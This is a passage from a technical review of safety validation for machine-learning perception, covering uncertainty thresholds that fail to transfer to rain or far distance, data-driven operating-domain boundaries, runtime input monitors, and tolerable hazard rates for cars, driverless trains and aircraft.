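In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) used recorded data to examine whether a detector that meets its target in one condition also meets it in another. Their detector is an ensemble of four PointPillars networks, which find objects in LiDAR point clouds. The networks differ only in the random values used at the start of training, and a detection counts only if at least three of them contribute a box for it. Patel and Jung trained one ensemble on KITTI and another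 on nuScenes, a larger public collection of recorded drives.

The system calculates two uncertainty values for each detection. The "spatial" value rises as the boxes from the four networks overlap less, and the "existence" value rises as the networks' average confidence falls. The system rejects any detection whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold and passes the rest to the planner.

The performance target limits the share of wrong detections among the accepted ones. A detection is wrong if its box does not match an annotated car closely enough. Patel and Jung calculate this share for each frame and average it over all frames. Suppose one frame has one wrong detection among four accepted, a second has none among five, and a third has no accepted detections. The average is (0.25 + 0 + 0)/3, or 8.3%. Because a frame with no accepted detections counts as zero, a threshold that rejects almost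 every detection meets any limit.

The procedure for choosing a threshold starts with the strictest candidate and loosens it step by step until a statistical test no longer confirms that the share is within the limit. The last candidate that passed becomes the threshold. It meets the limit with at least 95% probability, but only for data like those used to choose it.

They then apply the same threshold in another condition and calculate a confidence interval for the share of wrong detections there. The target is "applicable" if the whole interval is within the limit, "not applicable" if the whole interval is above it, and "not determined" if the limit falls inside the interval. With a limit of 10%, for example, the target is applicable if the interval is 4% to 9%, not applicable if it is 12% to 20%, and not determined if it is 7% to 14%.

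Patel and Jung transferred thresholds in both directions between near and far detections, between clear weather and rain, and between the two datasets. The median distance, about 35 m on KITTI and 21 m on nuScenes, separated near from far. Changing the dataset also changes the sensor, the location and the trained detector, so this transfer served as a control. They fixed target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% in advance, along with 5% and 10% for exploration, and repeated everything with five random splits of the data.

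When each frame was counted as independent data, 168 of the 240 transfers had a definite outcome. At the 1% limit, the target was inapplicable in all five divisions only when the spatial threshold moved from nuScenes to KITTI. It was also inapplicable in one division after a move from near to far on KITTI, and in three after a move from far to near on nuScenes. At this limit, it was never inapplicable after a move between clear weather and rain.

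At the 10% limit, after moves into far distance and into rain, the target was not applicable in at least four of the five divisions for at least one of the two uncertainty values. It was always applicable after moves in the opposite directions. At the 0.1% and 0.01% limits, the datasets were too small to choose any threshold.

### Frames and recorded sequences

When Patel and Jung counted each recorded sequence as one independent data point, only five of the 240 outcomes remained definite. All five were "applicable" verdicts on nuScenes at the 10% limit.

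A nuScenes scene lasts about 20 s, with annotated frames half a second apart, so its roughly 40 frames show much the same cars, road and weather. If the detector mistakes a wall for a car in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. The 968 daytime rain frames come from only 24 scenes. One of the five divisions of the data left 414 rain frames for testing, but when whole scenes were divided up, each test part had only 9 to 12 rain scenes. To confirm a limit of 1%, the method needs at least 299 independent units for choosing the threshold and 368 for testing it, with no wrong detections accepted in any of them. The rain data reach this minimum if each frame counts as a unit, but if each scene does, even the whole nuScenes validation set of 150 scenes is too small.

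Patel and Jung also checked whether having frames from the same scene in both the selection and test data had distorted the result. When they kept each sequence whole in the split but still counted frames, the consistent failures appeared again. The verdicts therefore changed because of how they counted the evidence, not how they divided it.

The sequence count is the sounder basis, because the stated error probability holds only for independent data. A result of "not determined" does not show that the detector is safe in rain, since the target may be either met or missed. Patel and Jung recommend treating such a condition as unverified and recording more sequences in it. If the target is not applicable, the options are a separate threshold for that condition, a common threshold strict enough for several conditions, a restriction of the ODD, or an additional measure in tracking, sensor fusion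 or planning. A separate threshold for rain would also require the vehicle to recognise rain reliably.

### Why the ranking score did not show the failure in rain

Developers often judge an uncertainty value by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The table, which uses frames as the unit, shows how AUROC changed in four transfers after which the target was not applicable.

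| Transfer | AUROC | Share of wrong detections before rejection | Further change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 0.915 to 0.845 | 34% to 76% | None reported |
| Near to far, nuScenes | 0.729 to 0.655 | 19% to 51% | None reported |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | 0.844 to 0.856 | 33% to 42% | Wrong detections distributed differently over frames |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 0.749 to 0.905 | 35% to 55% | Lower uncertainty values on KITTI |

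In rain, the AUROC rose slightly while the average share of accepted wrong detections per frame rose from 9% to 17%. The AUROC measures how well the uncertainty value ranks wrong detections above correct ones, regardless of how many are wrong. Before the threshold was applied, the share of wrong detections rose from 33% to 42%, which raised the ratio of wrong to correct detections from 0.49 to 0.72, a factor of about 1.5. The threshold rejected nearly the same proportions of wrong and of correct detections as before, so the ratio among accepted detections rose by about the same factor. This would raise the share of wrong detections among all accepted ones from 12% to about 17%, which matches the measured value.

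The per-frame average rose more steeply because of which frames contained the wrong detections. One wrong detection is half of the accepted detections in a frame with two, but only a tenth in a frame with ten. AUROC also doesn't account for how wrong detections are distributed across frames.

AUROC improved considerably from nuScenes to KITTI, even though the target was missed. The median spatial uncertainty of correct detections was 0.23 on nuScenes and 0.12 on KITTI, so a threshold chosen on nuScenes was too loose for KITTI. It accepted about 25% of the wrong detections there, compared with 8% on nuScenes. A shift in all values that preserves their order leaves AUROC unchanged but can change which detections a fixed threshold accepts.

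The evidence does not show that rain itself caused the increase in wrong detections, because the clear and rainy scenes also differ in location and traffic. Patel and Jung identified rainy scenes by searching the scene descriptions for the word "rain". These descriptions do not give the rain's intensity or distinguish falling rain from a wet road.

### The cost in missed cars

When the system rejects a correct detection, the planner gets no information about a real car. Of the transferred thresholds that met the 1% limit, none accepted more than 29% of the correct detections. Choosing the threshold in the same condition where it was used hardly helped, as the median share accepted was still at most 33%. Some thresholds accepted almost nothing and met the limit only because empty frames count as zero.

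These percentages exclude the cars that the ensemble missed. On nuScenes, after about half the planned training, its detections matched only 39.8% of the annotated cars. If the system accepted 29% of those detections, the planner would receive about 12% of the cars. On KITTI, the ensemble matched 85.8%, and the same calculation gives about 25%.

This would be a bad trade-off for the vehicle approaching a stopped car. Fewer wrong detections mean less unnecessary braking, but rejecting a detection of the stopped car has the same effect as missing it. The detection's uncertainty is also likely to stay high from one frame to the next, causing long runs of misses that make the tracker lose the car. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target, a minimum share of annotated cars that must reach the planner. Developers would test this target in the same conditions.

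The exact figures apply only to these detectors, because Patel and Jung tested one network design and one class of object. Some of the detections counted as wrong may also be real cars that nobody annotated. A better detector would lose fewer cars at the same limit, but developers would still have to report the share of correct detections it keeps with the test result.

### Noise limits that depend on the driving task

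Even a carefully measured limit may be too strict for one driving task and too loose for another. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) studied this in *When and How Severely* using Alpamayo R1, a model that takes camera images and produces a planned path with a written explanation. Because they tested a planner, not a detector, their limits apply to path errors and do not show how many objects the model missed.

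One study altered each of 1,996 recorded driving clips in eight ways: random pixel noise at four strengths (σ = 10, 30, 50 and 70), darkening, brightening, and two densities of fog. For each level of noise, it measured the average error between the planned path and the recorded one. A level was acceptable if this error was less than 15% above its value for clean images.

For all scenarios combined, the noise limit was σ = 50. At σ = 70, the average error in the classified clips exceeded the permitted value by only 5 mm (2.214 m against 2.209 m). Of the six scenario types with at least 30 clips, lane keeping and following a vehicle also had a limit of 50. Passing, turning right, stop signals and intersections stayed within the permitted error even at 70, the strongest noise tested, so the overall limit was too strict for these four. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that traffic lights and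 crossing vehicles stand out despite the noise, while following a vehicle requires a continuous estimate of distance.

The differences between these limits are less certain than they look. When Priyadershi and Frtunikj repeatedly redrew the clips at random, the limit for stop signals came out at 70 in only 56% of the repetitions, and for intersections in 58%. The corresponding figures were 87% for passing and 97.5% for turning right. But turning right had only 40 clips, and noise appeared to improve the planned path, which they attribute to the small sample. For lane keeping, the 95% interval runs from 10 to 70, the whole tested range. A seventh type, steering slightly to the right, had a limit of 30 but only seven clips.

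A higher noise limit also does not mean milder failures. Priyadershi and Frtunikj took the cases where the altered images changed the model's written explanation and grouped them by how far the path moved. For stop signals, 11.8% of these cases fell into the two most severe groups, compared with 2.9% for lane keeping. Noise rarely changes a decision to stop or go, but when it does, the path changes completely. They therefore propose two entries for each scenario, a noise limit and a share of severe failures. Severe means a large change in the path, because the recordings cannot show whether a collision would have followed.

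The spacing of the test levels also limits how precisely engineers can set any of these boundaries. The overall noise limit could be anywhere between 50 and 70, and Sun's boundary for rain lies between "medium" and "heavy". Patel and Jung divide near from far at the median distance, but among the detections their threshold accepted, the share of wrong ones was already rising at shorter distances.

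## Computing the boundary from recorded data

Some designers compute the region of permitted conditions from recorded drives because the records already contain many dependences between attributes. For example, people slow down in heavy rain, and heavy rain usually comes with dim light. Experts' lists and tests at a few chosen levels mostly set limits one attribute at a time. An expert can usually give a sensible range for rain or speed, but can rarely say how the permitted speed should change with rain, light and distance together.

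### Boxes and hulls around the data

Suppose a car has recorded data at up to 40 km/h in dry weather and up to 15 km/h in rain of up to 8 mm/h. Separate ranges for speed and rain form a box that permits every combination, including 40 km/h at 8 mm/h. The convex hull, which is the smallest region without dents that contains every record, is tighter. Its upper edge runs straight from 40 km/h in the dry to 15 km/h at 8 mm/h, passing through 27.5 km/h at 4 mm/h. The hull therefore permits 25 km/h in rain of 4 mm/h, although the car never drove faster than 15 km/h in rain.

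*Coverage Explorer* (2023), which generates tests for software-controlled machines, reports that several hulls bound the training data more tightly than one. Each hull is a convex polytope, a region with flat faces that a list of linear inequalities describes exactly. Using several hulls requires deciding how to group the records.

A hull excludes too much when there are very many attributes. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that a new point almost never falls inside the hull when there are more dimensions than records. If every pixel of a one-megapixel image counts as a dimension, a hull around 100,000 images will exclude almost every new image. Designers therefore have to compute the region from a short list of attributes, such as rain and speed.

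### The kernel method step by step

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, German Aerospace Center (DLR), 2026) builds the region from many small, soft-edged ones. The method starts with a table of records, each labelled as inside or outside the permitted conditions. It sets some inside records aside for calibration, scales all attributes to similar ranges, and merges records that the sensors could not tell apart. Without merging, a car waiting at a red light for one minute would add 600 identical records at ten a second and distort the region. The remaining inside records are the anchor points.

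Each anchor has a kernel, a function that gives every other condition a local affinity between 0 and 1:

local affinity = exp(−½ × sum over all attributes of (distance from the anchor / width)²)

For a single attribute, the affinity is 1 at the anchor, 0.61 at a distance of one width and 0.14 at two. The widths depend on the gaps between neighbouring anchors. The largest possible width is the median gap times √(ln *N*) for *N* anchors, or about 2.6 median gaps for 1,000 anchors. Isolated anchors get narrower kernels. If an anchor's nearest neighbour is three median gaps away along one attribute, the kernel's width in that attribute is about 22% of the maximum.

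The combined affinity of a condition is one minus the product of (1 − local affinity) over all anchors. For two anchors with local affinities of 0.6 and 0.5, it is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Many weak local affinities can also produce a high combined affinity. For example, a hundred anchors with a local affinity of 0.05 each give 0.994. The combined affinity measures closeness to recorded data, not the probability that a component works, although the same formula gives the probability that at least one of several independent events occurs.

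The next step excludes the known outside points. Developers choose the highest affinity that such a point may have, say 0.1. The algorithm finds the outside point with the highest combined affinity, picks the kernel that contributes most to it, and multiplies that kernel's squared widths by a fixed factor below 1. It repeats this until no outside point exceeds the limit. Suppose the condition with affinities 0.6 and 0.5 is an outside point and the factor is 0.5. Halving a kernel's squared widths squares its affinity at that point. The first halving changes 0.6 to 0.36, which lowers the combined affinity from 0.8 to 0.68. After five halvings, the combined affinity is 0.08.

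Finally, the held-out inside records determine the membership threshold. Developers choose a maximum rate of false exclusions, for example 10%. With 99 held-out records, the threshold is then their tenth-lowest affinity. A future inside record falls below this threshold with probability at most 10%, provided that it is exchangeable with the held-out records, meaning that their order carries no information. A maximum rate of 1% requires at least 99 held-out records. The threshold must also be higher than the limit for outside points, and the algorithm checks this at the end.

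The budget is an average over all inside records, so if only 5% of them show rain, the region could exclude every rainy record without exceeding a budget of 10%.

### Benchmarks with a known boundary

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial regions whose true boundaries they knew, using 1,000 anchors and 100,000 test points for each. They compared it with the convex hull and with five one-class methods, which also learn a region from inside examples alone:

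- A kernel density estimate measures how densely the records lie.
- A Gaussian mixture describes them with a few bell-shaped clusters.
- The nearest-neighbour method uses the distance to nearby records.
- A one-class support vector machine fits a boundary around the records.
- Isolation Forest scores how easily random cuts separate a point from the rest.

The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. Precision is the share of accepted points that are truly inside, and recall is the share of inside points that the method accepts.

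| Method | Five attributes | Banana | Two discs | Ring | Square with a corner cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel method | 0.856 | 0.970 | 0.985 | 0.990 | 0.992 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.692 | 0.986 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.882 | 0.983 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.854 | 0.970 | 0.984 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.868 | 0.337 | 0.997 | 0.817 | 0.995 |
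| Isolation Forest | 0.675 | 0.821 | 0.972 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| Convex hull | 0.632 | 0.332 | 0.482 | 0.901 | 0.988 |

The kernel method is never the most accurate on the benchmarks, and the much simpler nearest-neighbour distance comes within about 0.002 of it on all of them. Christensen and colleagues do not claim that their method is the most accurate. They argue for it because it gives the same result on every run, has a bounded score and handles known outside points explicitly. The benchmarks are clearer evidence against the hull, which includes the gap between the two discs and the hollow of the banana.

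The five-attribute region also shows why the threshold needs calibration. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the kernel method accepted 86.4% of the points outside the region, because the weak contributions of many anchors added up. In separate tests with calibrated thresholds and a false-exclusion budget of 10%, the false-exclusion rate was between 9.9% and 10.4%. The method correctly excluded at least 93.6% of the outside points at every budget tested.

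### Two collision-avoidance systems

The real-world test used two experimental systems that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft, one by climbing or descending and the other by turning. Christensen and colleagues computed a region for each system, using 622,110 anchors for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one. They then compared each region with the system's known operating domain at a million points.

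Precision stayed above 99% at every threshold. But with a false-exclusion budget of 10%, the computed regions contained only 59.2% and 46.1% of the test points inside the known domains. The regions leave out large parts of the domains because the recorded flights never covered them. This is consistent with the budget, which applies only to future records that resemble the existing ones.

In a further experiment, the permitted conditions excluded the last 8 s before closest approach when the height difference was at most 300 ft. The convex hull accepted 54.7% of new points from this excluded region, and the kernel method accepted 4.2%. When the kernel method used points from the region as constraints, it accepted only 0.55%.

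Both known domains are boxes with no dependences between attributes, so the test could not show whether the method recovers dependences, apart from this exclusion. The inputs were also positions, speeds and times, not images. The method handles some attributes poorly. For example, it treats headings of 179° and −179° as far apart, although they differ by only 2°.

### What the proofs cover

Christensen and colleagues prove that the shrinking always ends, provided that no anchor coincides with an outside point. Shrinking a kernel lowers its affinity at every outside point, so after a finite number of steps the kernel contributes too little for the algorithm to select it again.

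The order of the data does not affect the result either, given exact arithmetic and fixed rules for ties. In 20 shuffles of the data, rounding changed the affinities by at most 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵. The random choice of held-out records still has to be the same in each run.

They also prove convergence in volume, meaning that the volume where the computed and true regions differ tends to zero as anchors are added. The proof assumes at least two attributes, a bounded region with a sufficiently regular edge, and anchors drawn independently and evenly from the whole region. It covers the region before any shrinking. The result would fail if the widths were not adjusted to the gaps. In one benchmark without this adjustment, the computed region spread further beyond the true edge as anchors were added.

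Recorded drives do not satisfy these assumptions, because they mostly cover common conditions and frames from one drive resemble each other. This resemblance also weakens the threshold's guarantee. If developers hold out random frames, most of them lie close to anchors from the same drive and so have high affinities. The threshold is then too high, and the region may exclude far more than 10% of the frames from a new drive. Holding out whole drives avoids most of this problem.

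### Similar conditions are not reliable conditions

Even a region that matches the records perfectly does not show whether the component works there. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the region includes any unsafe conditions that appear among the inside records and excludes valid conditions that nobody recorded.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that membership can be a poor indicator of reliability. Its detector, which looks for the runway in images from a landing aircraft, made an error in 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images. One check accepted only images taken from a position and attitude within the specified domain. Another accepted only images whose brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges resembled the training data. By the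 paper's figures, the error rate was 19.6% among images that passed the domain check and 19.5% among those that passed both. Together, the two checks rejected 35% of the images.

Checks of this kind are more useful when images differ strongly from the training data. With the strongest pixel noise, the detector failed on 81.6% of the images, and the resemblance check rejected all of them. But it accepted most images with a medium "frosted" blur, and the detector failed on 41% of those. In medium fog, it rejected 79% of the images, although the detector was right on three quarters of those rejected. The kernel method is more complex than these checks, but it does not use the detector's errors either. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) likewise argue that such checks should be judged by the wrong predictions they catch, not by how well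 they recognise unfamiliar data.

Reliability also depends on the detector. In *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) added controlled amounts of fog, low light, rain and snow to 7,481 street images and ran three vehicle detectors on them. A detector passed a weather setting if its F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, was at least 0.65. One detector passed 3,007 of the 4,201 settings, another passed 2,266 and the third passed 489. The three disagreed at 62.5% of the settings. A region computed from the weather settings alone would be the same for all three detectors, despite these differences.

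The detector that scored best on clear images was the only one to fail in medium fog with the lowest light, so a good result in clear weather did not guarantee a good result in worse conditions.

### Adding reliability to the region

To support a safety claim, developers have to test the component inside the computed region and permit operation only in the parts where it meets its requirement. Li and colleagues show how to find such a performance boundary with fewer tests. They combine nine levels each of fog, low light and rain, which gives 729 settings. A statistical model estimates the score at untested settings, and the procedure next tests the setting expected to remove the most doubt about which settings pass. The procedure stopped after 69 tests on average. In 188 of 190 runs, it misjudged at most 5% of the failing settings and at most 5% of the passing ones.

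In the other two runs, the procedure missed one failing setting out of six and one out of thirteen. It can easily overlook small areas of failure, and a single one can matter for safety. Li and colleagues also used edited images and leave open whether the boundaries hold in natural weather on new roads. An average F1 score of 0.65 does not set a limit on dangerous misses, so developers would need a requirement derived from the hazard, with a confidence bound from independent recordings.

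Developers should label whole conditions as inside or outside the boundary after testing them, rather than labelling every frame on which the detector failed as an outside point. A detector that misses 5% of frames in dry weather leaves failures scattered among the successes. If each failed frame were an outside point, the algorithm would cut a small hole around it, and the result would show which frames failed instead of the conditions in which failures are frequent.

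### Rare conditions, missing attributes and outside points

Rare conditions have few anchors, with narrow kernels, so the region usually excludes them. This is cautious but makes the vehicle unavailable in conditions it may handle well. The region can also include conditions on too little evidence, since a single record can place its immediate surroundings inside it, whereas Patel and Jung needed hundreds of independent units to confirm an error limit of 1%. The merging step keeps a count of the records behind each anchor, and developers should report these counts with the region.

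No computation can find a dependence on an attribute that nobody recorded. The take-off example of Kaakai and colleagues left out air temperature, so a point could have a high affinity however warm the air was. They note that a monitor may not be able to detect such data in operation, because engineers who knew what to look for would already have included the attribute. Recording more attributes helps, but it also spreads the same data over more dimensions.

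People also decide whether each record counts as inside or outside the boundary. Dario and colleagues found that only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images in a public runway dataset met their specification's position and attitude limits, and they removed the rest before training. A region computed with every image counted as inside would have included conditions that the specification excludes.

In aviation, EASA's guidance makes the applicant, usually the manufacturer, responsible for defining and validating the domain's parameters. EASA (2026) proposed a third issue of the guidance, with comments due by 12 August 2026. Christensen and colleagues list objectives in the current and proposed issues to which their method could contribute, but they do not claim that it fulfils any.

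The applicant also has to choose the affinity limit for outside points and the false-exclusion budget. The limit applies only at the outside points in the data, so a dangerous condition that nobody recorded or labelled may lie inside the region. Experts must therefore write down exclusions such as snow or a low sun, even when the rest of the boundary comes from data.

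## Setting the tolerable hazard rate

Someone has to decide how much harm is acceptable, because neither experts' lists nor recorded drives show how often a hazard can be allowed to occur under the permitted conditions. Accident statistics can then help turn that decision into a number. Under ISO 21448, developers of road vehicles record the decision as an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum collision rate per kilometre. Railway engineers set a tolerable hazard rate (THR), which limits how often the hazard itself occurs, usually per hour of operation.

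### Five principles for accepting a risk

ISO 21448 names four principles from which developers can derive an acceptance criterion, and it permits others. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues say they know of only one other, "effectively no fleet incidents", which Stellet and colleagues proposed.

| Principle | Reasoning | Objection |
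|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Developers should keep reducing a risk until further measures would cost far more than they achieve | The lowest practicable risk may still be too high |
| Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) | A new technical system should add very little to the lowest death rate that people face anyway | The share allowed to one system is a convention |
| At least as good as the existing system (GAMAB or GAME) | People already accept the risk of the existing system | A new kind of function may have no comparable predecessor |
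| Positive risk balance (PRB) | The system should prevent more harm than it causes | A better total can hide more harm to one group, such as cyclists |
| Effectively no fleet incidents (ENFLI) | As the name suggests, the whole fleet should have practically no incidents | The limit for the same car gets stricter as more are sold |

The principles can lead to very different limits. EN 50126, the railway life-cycle standard, illustrates MEM with a lowest death rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per person per year, to which one technical system may add 10⁻⁵. For someone who spends 500 hours a year near the system, that is 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If a manufacturer sells 100,000 cars, each driven for 5,000 hours, and accepts a 1% chance of a single incident in the whole fleet, ENFLI gives a limit of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour. ALARP gives no number, so engineers usually apply it below an upper limit taken from another source.

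### Unintended braking and rear-end collisions

In the worked example in ISO 21448, the hazard comes from a false positive. A car with automatic emergency braking brakes for an obstacle that is not there, and the car behind runs into it. In the reconstruction of this example by Betschinske and colleagues, unintended braking must not be more likely than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. The standard does not state the principle behind this requirement, but they interpret it as a positive risk balance.

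The benchmark is the average distance between rear-end collisions:

*B* = *M*/*A*

Here *M* is the distance that all vehicles drive in a year and *A* is the number of rear-end collisions in that year. In an invented example, a country's vehicles drive 700 billion km in a year and have 200,000 such collisions, or one every 3.5 million km. Because such statistics are uncertain, the standard suggests using the upper bound for distance and the lower bound for collisions. With bounds of 720 billion km and 180,000 collisions, the benchmark becomes 4 million km per collision, which is stricter for the braking system.

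Some rear-end collisions happen after the human driver in front braked for a good reason, and these should not count towards a limit on unjustified braking. If they make up half the total, the benchmark rises to 8 million km. A safety factor of 2 then raises it to 16 million km.

Betschinske and colleagues point out that this criterion is too strict in that most unintended braking does not lead to a collision, but too lenient in that emergency braking cannot prevent every rear-end collision. If a system prevents only 40% of rear-end collisions, it must cause fewer than it prevents to do more good than harm, which moves the limit to one in 40 million km.

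To correct for the excessive strictness, developers can convert the limit on harm into a limit on the hazardous behaviour:

limit on behaviour = limit on harm / (*P*(exposure) × *P*(no control) × *P*(severity))

Each probability is conditional on the preceding events. Suppose another vehicle is following closely in 20% of unintended braking events, and its driver fails to avoid a collision in 10% of those. If every collision counts as harm, the last probability is 1 and the product is 0.02. The system may then brake without cause once in 800,000 km, 50 times as often as it may cause a collision. Because the limit on braking is looser than the limit on collisions, it takes less testing to confirm.

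This conversion has weaknesses, some of which Putze and colleagues identified. The probabilities can depend on the system, since an automated car that tends to drive in dense traffic will more often have another vehicle close behind. If several kinds of hazardous behaviour lead to the same harm, the limit has to be divided among them. The three probabilities are estimates, but the formula treats them as exact.

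A vehicle that approaches a stopped car without braking will almost always hit it unless someone intervenes, so the conversion would leave the limit on this hazard close to the limit on collisions.

### A missed obstacle ahead of a freight train

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) uses a THR of 10⁻⁷ per hour for driverless freight trains running at up to 120 km/h. The hazard is that the detection system reports no obstacle when there is one. Railway standards group such rates into four safety integrity levels (SIL), and 10⁻⁷ is at the upper end of the SIL 3 range. If 1,000 trains each ran for 5,000 hours a year, the limit would allow one missed obstacle across the fleet every two years on average.

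The value comes from a discussion by Rangra and colleagues, who reason that a collision with a freight train endangers fewer people than one with a passenger train. That holds for the people on board but not for a person on the track, and a derailed tank wagon can endanger a whole neighbourhood. *safe.trAIn* (Zeller, 2025), a talk on driverless regional trains, accordingly lists protecting passengers from heavy obstacles and protecting people on the track as separate objectives.

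Gleirscher and colleagues also cite ATO-RISK, a project of the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research (DZSF), in support. They report that it recommends SIL 3 as the strictest level obstacle detection needs and describes conditions in which a weaker level might be enough.

Under a European regulation, railways can show that a risk is acceptable by applying a recognised code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one, or estimating the risk explicitly. ATO-RISK used all three, according to the project summary from DZSF (2024). Braband, Kinas and colleagues describe the method in *Scientific Railway Signalling Symposium 2023*, edited by Oetting and Milius (2023).

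For people on the track at a platform, the project could use an existing code of practice. The driverless metro in Nuremberg has run since 2008 under rules that require SIL 1 (at most 10⁻⁵ failures per hour) and a detector that finds a ball 30 cm across. The project applied these rules to mainline trains entering a station, because they move at speeds similar to the metro's. Trains that pass through without stopping are faster, so they needed a separate analysis.

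No code of practice covers obstacle detection on open track. The analysts therefore assigned each failure to a class of accident, accounted for anything else that might prevent harm, and read the required level from a matrix. They chose this partly qualitative method because Germany has too little data to estimate all the probabilities separately.

The project also had to decide whose risk to count. It treats the laws against trespassing on the track as a code of practice that makes the risk to trespassers and suicidal people acceptable. The risk to children and disabled people needs an explicit analysis. However, a detector cannot reliably tell a trespasser from a lost child, and Braband and colleagues still call for the best possible detection of everyone.

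Other safety systems can lower the safety level that a function needs. Europe's Rail's *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2025) takes this into account for the software that drives the train. If that software runs the train too fast, automatic train protection slows it down. Train protection does not react to a fallen tree, so other systems lower the level needed for obstacle detection much less.

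### Comparison with a train driver

ATO-RISK checked its results against estimates of human error. For a clearly recognisable obstacle, one method gave a driver error probability of 0.1% and another gave 0.29% to 0.86%. When it is not immediately clear whether an object is an obstacle, the second method gave probabilities of up to 100%.

*Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) argues, on intuitive and legal grounds, that driver performance is a legitimate basis for obstacle detection targets. It draws on simulator studies with human subjects, and measurements from such studies could replace some of these estimates.

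Zeller's project sets its target per obstacle, not per hour. Its perception system may miss 1% of obstacles, which the project considers "overall as good as driver" because regional trains seldom encounter one. Comparing this target with an hourly limit requires knowing how often trains encounter obstacles. If a train encounters one every 10,000 hours, a 1% miss rate gives 10⁻⁶ missed obstacles per hour, ten times the limit for the freight train. At the same encounter rate, a human driver who misses 0.29% to 0.86% of obstacles would also exceed that limit, by a factor of about 3 to 9. If a train encounters an obstacle only once every 100,000 hours, a 1% miss rate just meets the limit.

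### Whether railway standards have adopted the value

There is no sign of an official limit yet. In 2023, Gleirscher and colleagues noted that the EN 5012x series did not yet cover driverless trains, though they expected any official limit to be no stricter than 10⁻⁷ per hour. In April 2025, Zeller reported that the railways still had no safety standard for AI-based perception. Europe's Rail left perception to a separate part of its programme and, in December 2025, listed new safety clauses for the EU's technical specifications as a possible next step. Anyone who uses 10⁻⁷ per hour today has to justify it for the specific train and route.

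### The aviation figure

Aviation has had official figures for decades. EASA's guidance on aircraft systems, AMC 25.1309, limits each catastrophic failure condition, usually one that would destroy the aircraft, to about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The limit is based on past accidents. Serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. The guidance assumes that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divides the 10⁻⁷ equally among them.

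It calls the figure of 100 arbitrary. Rail engineers who set a THR for missed obstacles face the same difficulty, because the limit for each hazard depends on how many hazards the train has.

The limit is 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for conditions one level below catastrophic, which could kill or seriously injure a small number of occupants. The figure for the freight train is the same, and the reasoning about the number of people at risk is similar.

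### A limit on the average or in each condition

A THR "for the specified conditions" can limit either the average hazard rate over all permitted hours or the rate in each condition separately. The difference matters if, for example, a train runs in fog 1% of the time and its obstacle detector is much less reliable then.

| Condition | Share of hours | Hazards per hour in that condition | Contribution to the average |
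|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 1% | 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| No fog | 99% | 10⁻⁸ | 0.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| All | 100% | – | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

The average hazard rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ is only slightly above the freight limit, but the rate is about a thousand times higher in fog than without it. About 91% of the hazards occur in the 1% of hours with fog. An average over conditions also depends on how often each condition occurs. If there were fog in 5% of the hours, the average would be about five times the limit.

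The case for limiting the average hazard rate is that it determines how many accidents happen in total. A strict limit in a very rare condition can cost a lot and prevent almost no harm. Benchmarks from traffic statistics are also averages, which include human driving in fog, and AMC 25.1309 uses averages per flight hour. Under ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions in road vehicles, rarity lowers the required integrity level. The classification table in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) assigns the highest level, D, to the most severe and least controllable hazards in common situations, but only level A to the same hazards in very rare ones.

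A separate limit for each condition protects the people who are present when the risk is high. Someone who works beside a foggy line every morning gains little from a detector that performs well in the afternoon sun. The operator also knows that there is fog when the train departs, and the relevant risk is then 10⁻⁵ per hour. A limit for fog stays valid when the train moves to another route, whereas an average across conditions has to be recalculated.

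Existing methods partly do this. ATO-RISK treated arriving and passing trains separately. Louhichi and Sassi's method requires each component to stay within its permitted failure rate in all the weather that the train's ODD allows. For ISO 21448, Abbaspour and colleagues describe how developers break down an overall criterion into measurable targets for each class of scenario.

Dividing an average limit among conditions can give each condition a different limit. If half of a total of 10⁻⁷ per hour is allocated to fog, and fog makes up 0.01 of operating time, its limit is 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ divided by 0.01, or 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour of fog. The detector's hazard rate in fog would have to be halved to meet this limit, whereas a limit of 10⁻⁷ in every condition would require a hundredfold reduction.

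It therefore makes sense to limit both the average hazard rate and the rate in each permitted condition. If the second limit were 10⁻⁶, the hazard rate in fog would have to fall by a factor of ten, and the average would drop to 2 × 10⁻⁸. Choosing this second limit is again a matter of judgement. It could be the rate at which human drivers miss obstacles in the same fog, because they see less there too, but statistics seldom record how many hours people drive in fog.

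### Excluding the fog

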